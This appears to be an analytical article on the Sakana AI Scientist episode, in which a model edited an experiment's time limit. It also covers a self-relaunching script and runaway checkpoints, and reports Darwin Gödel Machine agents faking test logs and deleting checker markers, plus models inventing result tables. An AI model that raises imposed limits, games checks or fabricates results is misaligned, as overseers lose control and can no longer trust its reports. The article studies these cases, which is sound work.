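# The Sakana AI Scientist's edit of its own time limit, and how it was reported and classified

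## The AI Scientist and what its makers reported in August 2024

The AI Scientist is a program that uses large language models to carry out machine-learning research, from the first idea to a finished paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released it in August 2024 with collaborators at two universities. The developers reported then that it had behaved oddly when some experiments ran past their time limit. The language model edited code to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Press reports turned this into a story about an AI that had modified itself.

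The episode is minor but hard to classify. The edit turned up while the program was producing research papers for its developers, not during a test of its obedience. It was hardly an escape, since the developers reported no effect on any computer but their own. An action that was real and, as far as anyone has reported, harmless does not fit easily into a scheme that divides AI incidents into simulated misbehaviour and real loss of control. Editing code is also part of the AI Scientist's job, so deciding whether an edit departed from its task requires knowing which code changed and what the developers had told the system to leave alone. The published accounts give little detail on either point, and they conflict on whether the program ran in any kind of sandbox.

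### The system and its purpose

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied the release, describes a system intended to automate a whole research project. Earlier tools had helped with single parts of a project, such as brainstorming or writing code. The six authors worked at Sakana AI, at Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford, and at the University of British Columbia, where Jeff Clune and Cong Lu were based. They chose machine learning as the subject because a computer can run the experiments without anyone in a laboratory. In its launch post, Sakana AI wrote that it hoped eventually to use the process for "self-improving AI research in a closed-loop system".

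A person starts the program by supplying a template, which is a folder with a small working experiment, a script for drawing graphs and the skeleton of a paper. One experiment trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare and finishes within minutes. Lu and colleagues used three templates, for language modelling, diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step) and "grokking" (in which some neural networks begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data).

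From the template the program works through four stages.

1. **Ideas.** The program prompts a language model for research ideas. Each comes with a description, a plan of experiments and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. A search of Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, then weeds out ideas too close to published work.
2. **Experiments.** The model plans a list of experiments, changes the template's code to carry out the first, and receives the results once the code has run. It writes notes on them and revises the plan, for up to five rounds. If an experiment crashes or runs too long, the program returns the error to the model for another try.
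3. **Paper.** The model fills in the paper section by section from its notes and graphs, then searches for references over as many as twenty rounds.
4. **Review.** A separate component built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the paper by the guidelines of a large machine-learning conference and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The claim that the program's best papers would meet a conference's standard for acceptance rests on the automated reviewer, which deserves some caution. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to a 2022 conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 65%, against 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it also recommended accepting 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

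The developers put the cost at about $15 a paper. Their own tables support this figure for some language models but not others. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a batch of some fifty ideas cost about $250 and yielded 20 to 38 completed papers, or roughly $7 to $13 each. With GPT-4o, a batch cost about $300 and yielded only 13 to 16, or $19 to $23 each. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, attributes the $15 figure to the company and adds that the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had not run it themselves. Outsiders also depend on the developers' account of the incidents of August 2024.

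### Some terms

A language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent combines a model with ordinary software that acts on the text, for instance by running a command or saving a file, and then returns the result to the model as new input. In The AI Scientist, the open-source coding assistant Aider does much of this work. It sends the model an instruction and the relevant files, then writes the model's proposed changes into those files.

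The most important file here is experiment.py, the experiment file, which holds the code for the experiment. The model is instructed to rewrite it for each new idea. The developers also wrote a separate program, the harness, which prompts the model, runs the experiment file and returns any errors. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called The AI Scientist's code, but only the harness governs how the model itself operates. An edit to the harness would therefore come much closer to self-modification proper, in which a system changes the code or weights that produce its own behaviour.

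A time limit is the longest an experiment may run before the software stops it. In the reported case it was two hours. Such limits are routine, because a program stuck in a loop would otherwise occupy a machine indefinitely. It is not necessarily improper for an agent to adjust one. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) presents a system of AI agents that conduct studies with human participants, and its designers let the coding agent manage its own timeout up to a fixed maximum. A reader needs to know, among other things, whether Sakana's developers had given similar permission before calling the edit a violation.

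A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that stops a program from affecting anything outside it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a paper on a more recent research agent, describes one example. Each experiment runs in its own container, a sealed-off software environment that the system deletes afterwards. The container has 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, a time limit of five to ten minutes. By default, the network is also off while the experiment runs, and a check beforehand rejects code that calls certain functions, including the usual ways for a Python script to start another program.

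The last two terms come from forecasting. A forecasting question asks whether a specified event will happen by a certain date, and people answer it with probabilities. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the final answer is Yes or No. If a question asks whether an AI system will act against its operators' wishes "outside a test", the time-limit edit might or might not count, depending on the criteria for permission, harm and the boundary of the system's environment.

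### What the developers reported

The launch post and the paper give overlapping but not identical accounts. The post's account is in a short section headed "The AI Scientist Bloopers", and the paper's is in a paragraph headed "Safe Code Execution" in its discussion of limitations and ethics.

Both accounts include a script that relaunched itself. In one run, according to Lu and colleagues, the model added a system call (a request to the computer's operating system) to the experiment file that started the same script again. Each new copy did the same, and the number of running processes grew until someone had to intervene by hand. Sakana AI described the script in its post as "endlessly calling itself" but did not mention the intervention. This was arguably the more troublesome of the two events in the post, since a person had to end it, though nothing in either account suggests that the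 copies spread to another machine.

Only the paper mentions the storage problem. Researchers training a neural network usually save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's current state, every so often. In another run the model changed the code to save one at every update, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. This seems to be an ordinary programming mistake, since there was no obvious limit the model was getting around. The developers listed it because that paragraph was about what can go wrong when generated code runs without much supervision.

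The attempts to extend the time limit are different because the edits targeted a constraint that the developers had set. Lu and colleagues wrote in the paper that the system "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" when experiments ran over. In the launch post, Sakana AI wrote that the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period". "The code" leaves open which file was involved, but "its own code" suggests the program that runs The AI Scientist, and someone who had read only the post would have had little reason to think of an experiment script. The post included screenshots of the edits, which are better evidence of which file was edited than either sentence.

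The post and the paper also differ in tone. Sakana AI's post presents the edits as bloopers and introduces them as ways in which the system "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success". That phrase attributes a motive to the system, but neither text includes any record of the model's reasoning to support it. The paper is drier and expresses more concern. It calls the behaviour creative, but says that "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints" has potential implications for AI safety, and it cites a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues of cases in which evolutionary algorithms found solutions their designers had not intended.

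Neither the post nor the paper gives a count of the time-limit edits. The post uses "occasionally" for this sort of behaviour in general and describes the time-limit edit as a single case, while the paper uses "in some cases". The paper's tables for three templates and four language models give a rough idea of how much the system ran. They add up to 616 ideas, of which 515 passed the novelty check and 290 became completed papers. But Lu and colleagues did not report how many experiments hit the time limit, or how often the model responded by shortening the experiment, as they would have wanted. Nor did they report which of the four models wrote the edits, or whether the incidents came from the runs in the tables or from earlier development. Both texts describe attempts, and neither makes clear whether a raised limit ever took effect.

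Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing", and noted that the model occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which added to the risk. To sandbox the program, they advised running it in a container, limiting its internet access to Semantic Scholar and capping its storage. A storage cap would have dealt with the checkpoints, but it would not have stopped the model from changing a time limit written in a file it was free to edit.

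The developers also described a benefit of the same loose restrictions. They had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and every run that produced a paper had fixed the error without being asked. As with the time-limit edits, the model changed code to remove an obstacle to finishing the experiment. The developers were pleased with the folder fix but uneasy about the time-limit edits because they had left out the folder by accident and set the limit on purpose. Whether the model could have known this depends on what its instructions contained.

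### Later versions

These reports concern the first version, which was built around Aider. *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented a successor that writes its own starting code and explores many variants of an experiment in a branching search. One of three papers it generated scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the team withdrew it as planned. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) described both the template-based and the template-free approach, and acknowledged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. In October 2026 Sakana AI released a third system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026). It is built around command-line coding agents that run experiments in parallel inside containers.

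## How a timeout message led to an edit of the time limit

The first version of The AI Scientist treated a timeout like any other programming error. When an experiment ran past two hours, the system sent the model a one-line notice that the run had timed out, then ran whatever code the model returned. Besides the notice, the model had only the script and an instruction that apparently did not mention a time limit.

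### The edit-and-retry loop

The experiment stage begins with a single long instruction, which Lu and colleagues printed in an appendix. The developers give the model the research idea, the results of the unmodified template and a limit on the number of runs, which was five in the main experiments. They ask it to plan all the runs and then write the code for the first. They tell it that after each change "we will run the command" that starts the experiment file and saves its output in a numbered folder.

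The model has up to four attempts to get each experiment to finish without an error and within 7,200 seconds, and it can see the history of its earlier attempts. It receives both crashes and timeouts as errors to fix. A crash usually means the code has a bug, whereas correct code can time out because the experiment is too big.

An idea in the paper's appendix suggests how that could happen. The grokking template trains a small network three times on each of four datasets, from different random starting points, for 12 runs in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed repeating this for 16 network sizes. That would take 192 runs, or about 38 in each of the five experiments, and the larger networks would be slower to train. The model still rated the idea 7 out of 10 for feasibility. Lu and colleagues do not say whether this idea ever hit the time limit.

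Most experiments probably finished well within the two-hour limit. The developers ran most of their work over about a week on one machine with eight GPUs, the processors generally used to train neural networks. That is roughly 1,340 GPU-hours, or 2.6 for each of the 515 ideas that passed the novelty check, and each idea could involve several experiments. Two-hour runs must therefore have been unusual, unless many experiments shared a GPU.

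### The edit in the screenshots

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people working with them. It reproduces the screenshots from Sakana AI's launch post and includes a new account from the developers. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both this paper and the AI Scientist paper, so it is not an independent check on the episode.

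The sequence starts with the message "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds". According to the setup instructions in *AI Scientist*, a public copy of the code, run 0 is the unmodified template, so run 2 was the model's own second experiment. The first had presumably finished in time, because the program moves on only after a run succeeds.

The model replied with a short plan, visible in the screenshot, to modify the experiment file to increase the limit or add some mechanism for handling timeouts. The edit increased the limit from two hours to four, according to the caption by Dharna and colleagues.

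Lu and colleagues had called such extensions arbitrary, and four hours looks like a guess. The message didn't show how far the experiment had got, so the model could not have calculated how much more time the experiment needed. The caption also describes the AI as having "doubled down" on the change, which could mean that it had already tried something similar or could be a pun on doubling the limit. The developers' account mentions no earlier attempt.

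### Why the model did not shorten the experiment

The developers wanted the model to make the experiment faster. They did not name a method, but ordinary ones include training for fewer steps, using a smaller network or running fewer repeats. The language-modelling template, for example, trains three times on Shakespeare and once on each of two other datasets, so leaving out a dataset would have saved time without changing the limit.

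When a Python program crashes, it normally prints the line where it failed, which gives a model somewhere to start. The timeout message contained a run number and a time limit but did not identify the slow part of the program. To speed up the experiment, the model would have had to work out from the code what had taken two hours, whereas it could raise the limit by changing one number.

The instruction did not correct for this. The developers told the model how many runs it had, but the version printed in the paper does not mention how long a run could last. An earlier prompt, used for generating ideas, warned that the model would not have "any additional resources or datasets", but a model could hardly have inferred a two-hour limit from that. An outside commentator who read the released prompts and code comments also found no mention of the limit, though Aider adds its own text to what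 the model sees.

The developers later said that they "gave it a two-hour budget". The software did allow each run two hours, but that does not mean anyone told the model about the budget before the first timeout.

There was a scientific reason to avoid a shorter experiment. The developers had supplied results from the unmodified template as a baseline and had told the model not to rerun it. If the model then trained its new version for half as many steps, a worse result might reflect the shorter training rather than the idea. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the system struggled to run fair comparisons that controlled for running time. But there is no sign that the model considered any of this. Both options in its plan were about the timeout, and neither involved a smaller experiment.

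Small edits may also be typical of the system. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the released version with GPT-4o and found that each round of editing increased the number of characters in the code by only 8% on average. Character count is a crude measure, since an important change can be short, but the result is consistent with a model that more readily patches an existing script than redesigns an experiment.

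### Which file contained the limit

The commentator who examined the prompts also compared the screenshot with the released code. The edited lines use Python's standard time.time() function to get the current time and compare it with a variable called og_t0. The released experiment files use the same variable in their timing code. The harness is in a separate file, perform_experiments.py, and its released version enforces the limit by a different method. This evidence suggests that the model was editing the experiment file, as the developers had asked it to, rather than the harness. That distinction matters for any claim that it rewrote its "own code".

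The variable name is good evidence about the file, and the model's plan also referred to experiment.py. It is less clear how the file came to contain a time limit. The released experiment files measure running time but do not stop the program after two hours, and the commentator could not match the screenshots to any of the published logs. The screenshots most likely came from an earlier version of the project in which the template contained its own limit. The commentator suggested this tentatively and asked the developers to clarify on GitHub, which hosts the code.

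In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues refer to "hardcoded time limits" and to edits of the system's "own execution scripts", but they do not explain where the limit was. In the original paper, Lu and colleagues list the 7,200 seconds among the settings for their final experiments, beside the number of attempts and the number of experiments. This is slight evidence that the limit was part of the harness by then, but Lu and colleagues do not say when the screenshots were taken.

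It is also possible that the model had written the timer itself. Its plan included adding a mechanism to handle timeouts, and it could have copied the figure of 7,200 seconds from an earlier error message. The screenshot would then show the model loosening a limit it had added to the file, leaving the developers' limit unchanged. This would explain why the released templates have no such timer, and perhaps why the phrase "doubled down" was used. This is a conjecture that a complete log of the run would confirm or rule out.

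### Whether the edit could have worked

If the experiment file contained the only time limit, the edit could have given the next attempt four hours, because the harness runs the file as the model left it. If the model had kept the new limit throughout, the longest possible running time for one idea, with five experiments and four attempts at each, would have risen from 40 hours to 80.

If the harness enforced the limit, the edit would not have helped. The harness runs the experiment file as a separate program and can stop it after two hours, whatever time limit the file contains. The model would have received the same message again and used another of its four attempts. The failure might have been hard to explain from the file alone, since the file would now have allowed four hours.

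There could also have been a limit in both places, in which case the experiment would have stopped at the shorter one. The edit would then have given the experiment more time only if the harness allowed more than two hours.

The wording of the error message does not show which of these arrangements was in place. Lu and colleagues describe a system that detects a timeout and reports it to the model, which sounds like a limit in the harness. But a script that stopped itself with an error after two hours would have produced a similar report by the same route. The developers' later description of such attempts as "easy to spot and patch" is no clearer, since it could refer to a successful edit that they noticed afterwards or an unsuccessful one that they found in the logs.

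### The script that relaunched itself

Ambiguous instructions probably explain the self-relaunching script as well. When the developers wrote that "we will run the command" after each change, they meant that the harness would run it. In the next line, they wrote that the proposed change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". They presumably wanted the edited file to work when the harness started it with that command, but a model could also read the line as requiring the new code to run the command itself.

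The model's own explanation, in the other screenshot, supports this reading. It wrote that the added line would make the next experiment start automatically after the current one. The developers had told it to plan a series of runs and then implement "the next thing on your list". Without a clear statement that a separate program would start each run, putting the start command in the script was not absurd.

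The result was still a bad programming error. The model had used os.system, a Python function that passes a command to the operating system and normally waits for it to finish. Each copy of the script would therefore have stayed open while the next one ran. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that the script ended by crashing, and left out the manual intervention that the original paper mentions.

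### Repairing an error or removing a barrier

Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a blog post about the episode, quotes Jimmy Koppel, a critic who had looked into the system in detail. Koppel thought the developers gave the model too much credit. He wrote that Aider works by "showing an LLM an error, and asking for a fix", and that a model that sees a timeout will naturally offer to remove it. The blog's author agreed that the system was not really trying to obtain more resources.

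Koppel's explanation closely matches the loop, except that the model in the screenshot doubled the limit instead of removing it. The explanation shows why the model changed something, since the program had asked for a repair. It does not by itself explain why the model chose this repair, because a faster experiment would also have eliminated the error. Explaining that choice requires the rest of the context. The timeout message named the limit, the instruction did not mention it, and a single number in the file seemed to control it.

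Dharna and colleagues argue that a system searching for ways to reach its goal may exploit any weakness in its surroundings. They describe the time-limit edit directly after a story about FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told them that it had found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered that memory to make the answer easier to match. FunSearch tests many programs and builds on those that score well, so later programs can inherit a trick that raises the score. The AI Scientist did not select among thousands of time-limit edits in this way. In the published case, a model responded to one error message, and Koppel's simpler account seems sufficient.

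Another commentator compared the model to a junior engineer. An inexperienced programmer whose code fails a test may raise the test's timeout or change what it checks, thinking the goal is to pass the test rather than to show that the code works. This comparison explains the edit without assuming any attempt to deceive. The model's output described the change beforehand, in text that the developers could read, which makes concealment unlikely.

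The same commentator conceded that the reason may not matter much, since a barrier is still gone if a model removes it without understanding what it is for. This seems right about the consequences. A model that removes a time limit through misunderstanding uses as much computing time as one that evades it deliberately, and the misunderstood relaunch command filled a machine with processes. An operator who wants a limit to hold has to plan for both.

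The reason for the edit matters more for deciding what an operator should do next, and for judging how far the episode can be used to predict the behaviour of other systems. If the model lacked information, it might be enough to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "Every run must finish within two hours; shorten any run that does not." If the model kept raising the limit after reading that instruction, the problem would be more serious. The developers' accounts of the episode do not mention testing this.

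The developers had some success with a similar fault. Lu and colleagues report that in an early version of the writing prompt, they told the model always to include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. When the model had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The developers resolved this by telling it to include only results that it had directly observed. Inventing data is a worse fault than raising a time limit, so this gives some reason to expect that a clearer instruction would have worked for the time limit too, though a limit that the model cannot edit would be safer.

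### Outside attempts to run the system

A student with strong Python skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning ran the experiments for Beel and colleagues. Setting up the software took about five hours. The team supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. Five of the twelve resulting experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. The developers had a similar failure rate with the same model, GPT-4o. In the language-modelling and grokking templates, 43 of its 95 novel ideas (45%) did not get through the experiment stage, but the developers do not separate timeouts from other failures.

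Beel and colleagues' summary of the system's shortcomings lists failed code, misleading results and invented numbers, but no edits to a time limit. Their experiments were a poor test for such edits. They wrote their own template, which trained a simple film-recommendation algorithm on a small dataset using an ordinary processor, so a run was unlikely to last two hours. They also used the released code, in which the harness enforces the limit. Unless the team had put a second limit in the experiment file, the model would have had no time limit it could edit.

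*AI Scientist in Practice* (2025) describes another reproduction, which kept to the original settings where possible and archived its raw logs, prompts and patched code. Logs are the best place to look for more cases, because they would show an edit next to the message that prompted it. To measure how often a model raises the limit, someone would have to give it experiments that regularly run over, with a limit in the file that it can edit, and count how often it raises the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

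## Whether the edit was self-modification, forbidden or contained

Calling the edit an AI's unauthorized change to itself combines two claims, that the edit was unauthorized and that the AI changed itself. Calling it a harmless event inside a sandbox adds two more, that it did no harm and that it happened in a sandbox. The evidence is good for some of these four claims and poor for others.

### Whose code the system edited

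The AI Scientist's own code could mean the harness, the experiment file or the language model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what text the model produces. A change to the weights or the harness could affect how the system behaves on every later task, while a change to the experiment file affects only the experiments on one idea.

The edit did not change the language models' weights. Lu and colleagues used models that other companies had already trained, and they describe no further training. The program does train small neural networks, such as one that learns from Shakespeare, but these are the subjects of its experiments and do not write code. Sakana AI planned to use open models for the self-improving research it hoped to do later, and a system could in principle retrain such models on its own findings. That would be self-modification, but the 2024 version did not retrain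 its language models.

There is no sign of a change to the harness either. An outside commentator pointed out that the variable in the screenshots belongs to the experiment file's timing code, and also thought that the released program gives the model no way to edit the harness. Aider does normally change only the files on its list, but the experiment file is an ordinary Python script, and once it is running it can usually rewrite any file that its user account may change. Without a sandbox, the model might therefore have been able to change the harness through that script, though nobody has reported that it did.

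The case for self-modification rests mostly on the developers' wording. In the launch post, Sakana AI wrote of the system "modifying and launching its own execution script", and Dharna and colleagues captioned the two screenshots as changes to "its own execution scripts". But the same caption places the relaunch command "within the experiment script", so "execution script" seems to be their name for the experiment file. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the system had tried to edit "the code", and they kept that wording in the supplement to the preprint of their 2026 paper.

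Programmers also call code their own when they wrote it. Even in that sense, the file was only partly the AI Scientist's own, because people had written most of it. In the test behind *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, the template had 6,260 characters. Aider added an average of 529 in the first round, 118 in the second and 21 in the fifth. All five rounds together account for about 12% of the final text. The screenshots show a different template, so these figures are only a rough guide.

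A better argument for calling the edit self-modification is based on its effects rather than on which file was changed. The limit governed how long The AI Scientist could spend on an experiment, so raising it changed the conditions under which the whole system worked, regardless of where the number was stored. But a program that frees up disk space also changes its own working conditions, and few people would call that self-modification. After the edit, the same model would have received the same prompts and responded to them as before. The new limit would probably not have lasted, either, because the code for each new idea starts from the developers' template. The program does keep an archive of finished ideas and reviews, which can influence later ideas.

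The edit therefore does not qualify as self-modification. The main doubt is whether the unpublished early version of the program separated the harness from the experiment as the released one does.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI later helped build a system that does modify itself by design. Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Four of its five authors also co-wrote the 2026 *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, in which Lu and colleagues cite it. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

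The process starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads the log of a task the agent attempted and proposes an improvement, and the agent then rewrites its own Python code to include it. The system tests the new version on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay in the archive because their descendants may be better. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

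After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults and requests in software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that generated several solutions and chose among them. These edits changed how the agent would handle every later task, including editing itself, whereas the time-limit edit had no comparable effect.

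Zhang and colleagues also found cases of what they call objective hacking. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and made up logs in which the tests passed. The researchers tried to fix this with the self-improvement process. They scored agents with a checker that looked for markers, which the agent's program printed whenever it really used a tool. Although the researchers had told the agents not to change the markers, one agent removed the code that printed them and got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

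In that case, the agent edited its own program despite an explicit instruction not to. The AI Scientist almost certainly did not edit its own program when it changed the time limit, and it probably had no explicit instruction against making that change.

### Whether anyone had forbidden the edit

"Unauthorized" can mean, strictly, that the operator had forbidden an action or, loosely, that the operator did not want it. The time-limit edit was unauthorized in the loose sense. The developers wanted shorter experiments, and they listed the edit among the system's unexpected and sometimes undesirable actions. Nobody seems to dispute what they wanted.

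The strict sense requires that the model broke a rule. The commentator found that nothing in the released prompts or code comments told the model not to change the time limit. Lu and colleagues wrote that the model was bypassing "the experimenter's imposed constraints", which sounds like disobedience, but software can impose a limit that nobody has mentioned to the model.

The developers did forbid other things. In the same instruction, they wrote in capitals that the model must not add command-line arguments, which are extra settings typed after a program's name. Lu and colleagues reprinted the instruction in the 2026 supplement, still without a time limit, though they may just have copied the 2024 wording.

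They had also given the model wide permission. In 2024 they attributed some of the system's surprising behavior to its "ability to arbitrarily edit the code", and they had programmed the harness to send timeouts back to Aider for a fix. The model had permission to change the file and did so in response to a request.

There is some basis for criticizing the model's judgment, but that does not mean the edit was forbidden. A competent assistant arguably does not need a rule for everything, and a human research assistant who ran into a limit of exactly 7,200 seconds, plainly chosen by a person, might well ask before doubling it. But the model had nobody to ask, because the retry loop ran without a person in it. Programmers also routinely raise default time limits that prove too short, and the error message gave no reason for this one.

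In another story that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers trained a program to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It succeeded partly by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No engineer would have used the coils that way, but nobody had given the program that constraint. After the physicists asked them not to do it again, the researchers removed those coils from the program's options and retrained it. Dharna and colleagues conclude that serious safety failures often come from assumptions that people forget to write down. The time-limit edit fits this description better than it fits rule-breaking.

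Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that capable systems treat guardrails "not as rules but as just another part of the environment". The time-limit edit is weak evidence for that. A model can only knowingly disregard a rule if something identifies it as a rule, and the limit appeared in the error message as the cause of a failed run.

*CodeScientist* (2025) describes another research system, whose prompt includes the missing information. It says that each attempt may run for at most 7,200 seconds, the same limit as Sakana's, and will be stopped after that. If an experiment reaches the limit, the model is asked to use less data, for instance half the training set, and to note that it has done so, but not to change the method. A model that tried to raise the limit after reading this would be acting against its operators' stated wishes, although even this prompt does not explicitly forbid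 editing a timer. In *Closing the empirical loop*, by contrast, the agent may adjust its own timeout within bounds, so a change from two hours to four could be fully permitted.

The missing early code could still change the answer, because the instructions for the runs in the screenshots may also have been different. If there was a comment beside the timer with an instruction not to change it, the edit would be a violation in the strict sense. If the prompt included a two-hour budget, the edit would closely resemble the *CodeScientist* case. If the model had added the timer itself, "unauthorized" would be hard to defend even in the loose sense.

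The developers described the episode in both 2024 and 2026 without mentioning any instruction to leave the time limit alone. Mentioning one would have made their point about safety much stronger, so there probably was none.

### Whether there was a sandbox

The developers' accounts conflict on whether the program was sandboxed. In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code", and they blamed this for the unexpected outcomes. In the launch post, Sakana AI proposed sandboxing to mitigate the problems, which suggests that the program had not been running in an effective sandbox. The commentator, going by the released code, said there had been no sandbox. But in 2026 the developers told Dharna and colleagues that they had let the system run code "within a controlled sandbox", and that it had still looked for ways to run longer.

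The 2026 statement is not independent confirmation, because the collection shares two authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, with the original paper. It is also hard to read as a correction. Lu and Clune also co-wrote that year's paper on The AI Scientist, and in the supplement to its preprint Lu and colleagues repeat that the program has "minimal direct sandboxing".

The descriptions may be compatible if "sandbox" means something different in each. "Minimal" sandboxing is still some sandboxing, and even without sandboxing "in the code", the developers could have run the whole program in a container or on a machine set aside for it. They may also have used the word for the ordinary arrangement in which each experiment had its own output folder and a time limit. This reading fits the wording of Dharna and colleagues, who mention the sandbox and the "hardcoded time limits" in the same sentence and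 describe the system as targeting the "evaluation sandbox". A folder and a timer would not make a sandbox in the usual sense, since neither stops a program from reaching the rest of the machine.

The commentator's denial is also slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Released code can show that the program does not create a sandbox for itself, but the developers could have set one up around it without that appearing in the code.

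Given the relaunching script and the checkpoints, any caps on processes or storage must have been absent or very high. This is some evidence against a container, but it does not rule one out, because an operator can run a container without setting such caps. In the 2026 supplement, Lu and colleagues added a limit on processes to the safeguards they had recommended in 2024.

The check in *AutoResearchClaw*'s stricter sandbox would have rejected the relaunching script. It also accepts only libraries from an approved list, which would have blocked the unfamiliar ones that The AI Scientist sometimes imported. The time-limit edit used an ordinary clock function, so it would probably have passed the check, but it would have had no effect because the operator sets the container's time limit outside the script.

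Whether there was a sandbox matters less for the time-limit edit than it may seem, because the edit would have taken place inside it. Changing a number in the experiment file did not give the program access to another machine, or to anything else it could not already reach. Dharna and colleagues head their account "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", which is accurate only if the constraint was the time limit and the edit took effect. In their accounts, the developers do not mention any breach of the boundary between the program and the outside world.

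In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues give the later, template-free version one hour for each experiment, half the earlier limit. A separate driver program starts each experiment and watches for timeouts. According to the paper's supplement, the generated code can exchange data with the operating system only by reading and writing files in that run's folder.

The supplement does not specify what enforces the restriction on file access. It describes running each script as a separate process, which does not by itself keep the script out of other folders. The generated code can also load datasets from Hugging Face, an online repository, so it presumably has some access to the internet. The admission about minimal sandboxing is in the same supplement, in a discussion that covers both versions. The claim of restricted file access is therefore weaker evidence of isolation than it first appears.

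### What harm the incidents did

Nobody has reported any damage from the time-limit edit. At worst it cost some extra computing time or a wasted attempt.

The extra time would not have made a result false, although it could have made a comparison with the baseline unfair. Some of the system's other shortcuts were worse in this respect. Lu and colleagues report that in some language-modelling experiments, the model's code leaked information from later in the text to the network that was supposed to predict it. This made the network's scores look much better than they should have, which can mislead readers of the resulting paper.

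At least two of the three incidents did some small harm. The relaunching script took up someone's time, and the checkpoints used storage that other work might have needed. The developers do not mention lost data, a damaged machine or trouble for other users, and they do not say whether anyone else was using the same equipment.

Lu and colleagues also counted the unfamiliar libraries as a safety concern, a different kind of risk, but reported no bad result from them. One danger is that a model that guesses a package's name could install a malicious one, because attackers publish packages under names that differ by a letter or two from popular ones. In *Closing the empirical loop*, each requested package is checked for such misspellings, and its popularity, publisher and release history are checked too.

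The only evidence that the time-limit edit did no harm is that the developers didn't report any. This carries some weight because they voluntarily disclosed the other two incidents, including details unflattering to their system. But no outsider has examined a complete log of the run.

The unpublished early code could still change the answers on whether the edit was self-modification and whether it was permitted. Whether the edit was contained and whether it did harm depend more on how the developers had set up their machines.

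| Claim | Best evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| The system modified its own code | The edited timer matches code in the experiment file, and nothing points to a change in the harness or the weights | Very probably false, unless the early version divided the code differently |
| The developers had forbidden the edit | They did not want it, but the released prompts and code contain no rule against it | True in the loose sense and unsupported in the strict sense |
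| A sandbox contained the program | The developers wrote of "minimal direct sandboxing" in 2024 and 2026, and of a "controlled sandbox" in 2026 | Unresolved; strong isolation is unlikely, but no account mentions a breach |
| The edit did no harm | The developers report no damage from it, while the other two incidents used up processes and storage | Fairly firm for the time-limit edit, but it rests on the developers' word |

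## How the report became a story about an AI that rewrites itself

Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist on 13 August 2024. By the following evening, readers were commenting on a post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024). Some brought up Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The claim in the post's title, that an AI had modified its own code, came from Sakana AI. Journalists then added other claims, including that the episode had happened during security tests.

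### Sakana AI's phrase

Sakana AI used the phrase "modifying and launching its own execution script" twice in its launch post, in the summary near the top and in the section on bloopers, both times with an exclamation mark. The phrase fits the script that relaunched itself better than the time limit edit, which the post gives as a second example. A quick reader could easily combine the two and picture a system that rewrites the program it runs on and then restarts it. The developers were describing two separate runs, and the file edited in both was very probably the experiment file.

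Besides the words "its own", Sakana AI supplied the motive that later writers gave the system, by presenting the edits as attempts to increase its chance of success. The surprise in the story also came from the company, whose post lists the edits among the "interesting and unexpected things" that the system sometimes does. One Slashdot reader wrongly claimed that the company had never called the behaviour unexpected, and gave this as one reason for calling the story clickbait.

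The paper would have been a better guide than the launch post. Lu and colleagues wrote that the relaunch command was "in the experiment file", and they did not describe the code containing the time limit as the system's own. But the paper was 185 pages long and the passage was in its discussion of limitations, while the launch post had a short version with screenshots that was easy to quote.

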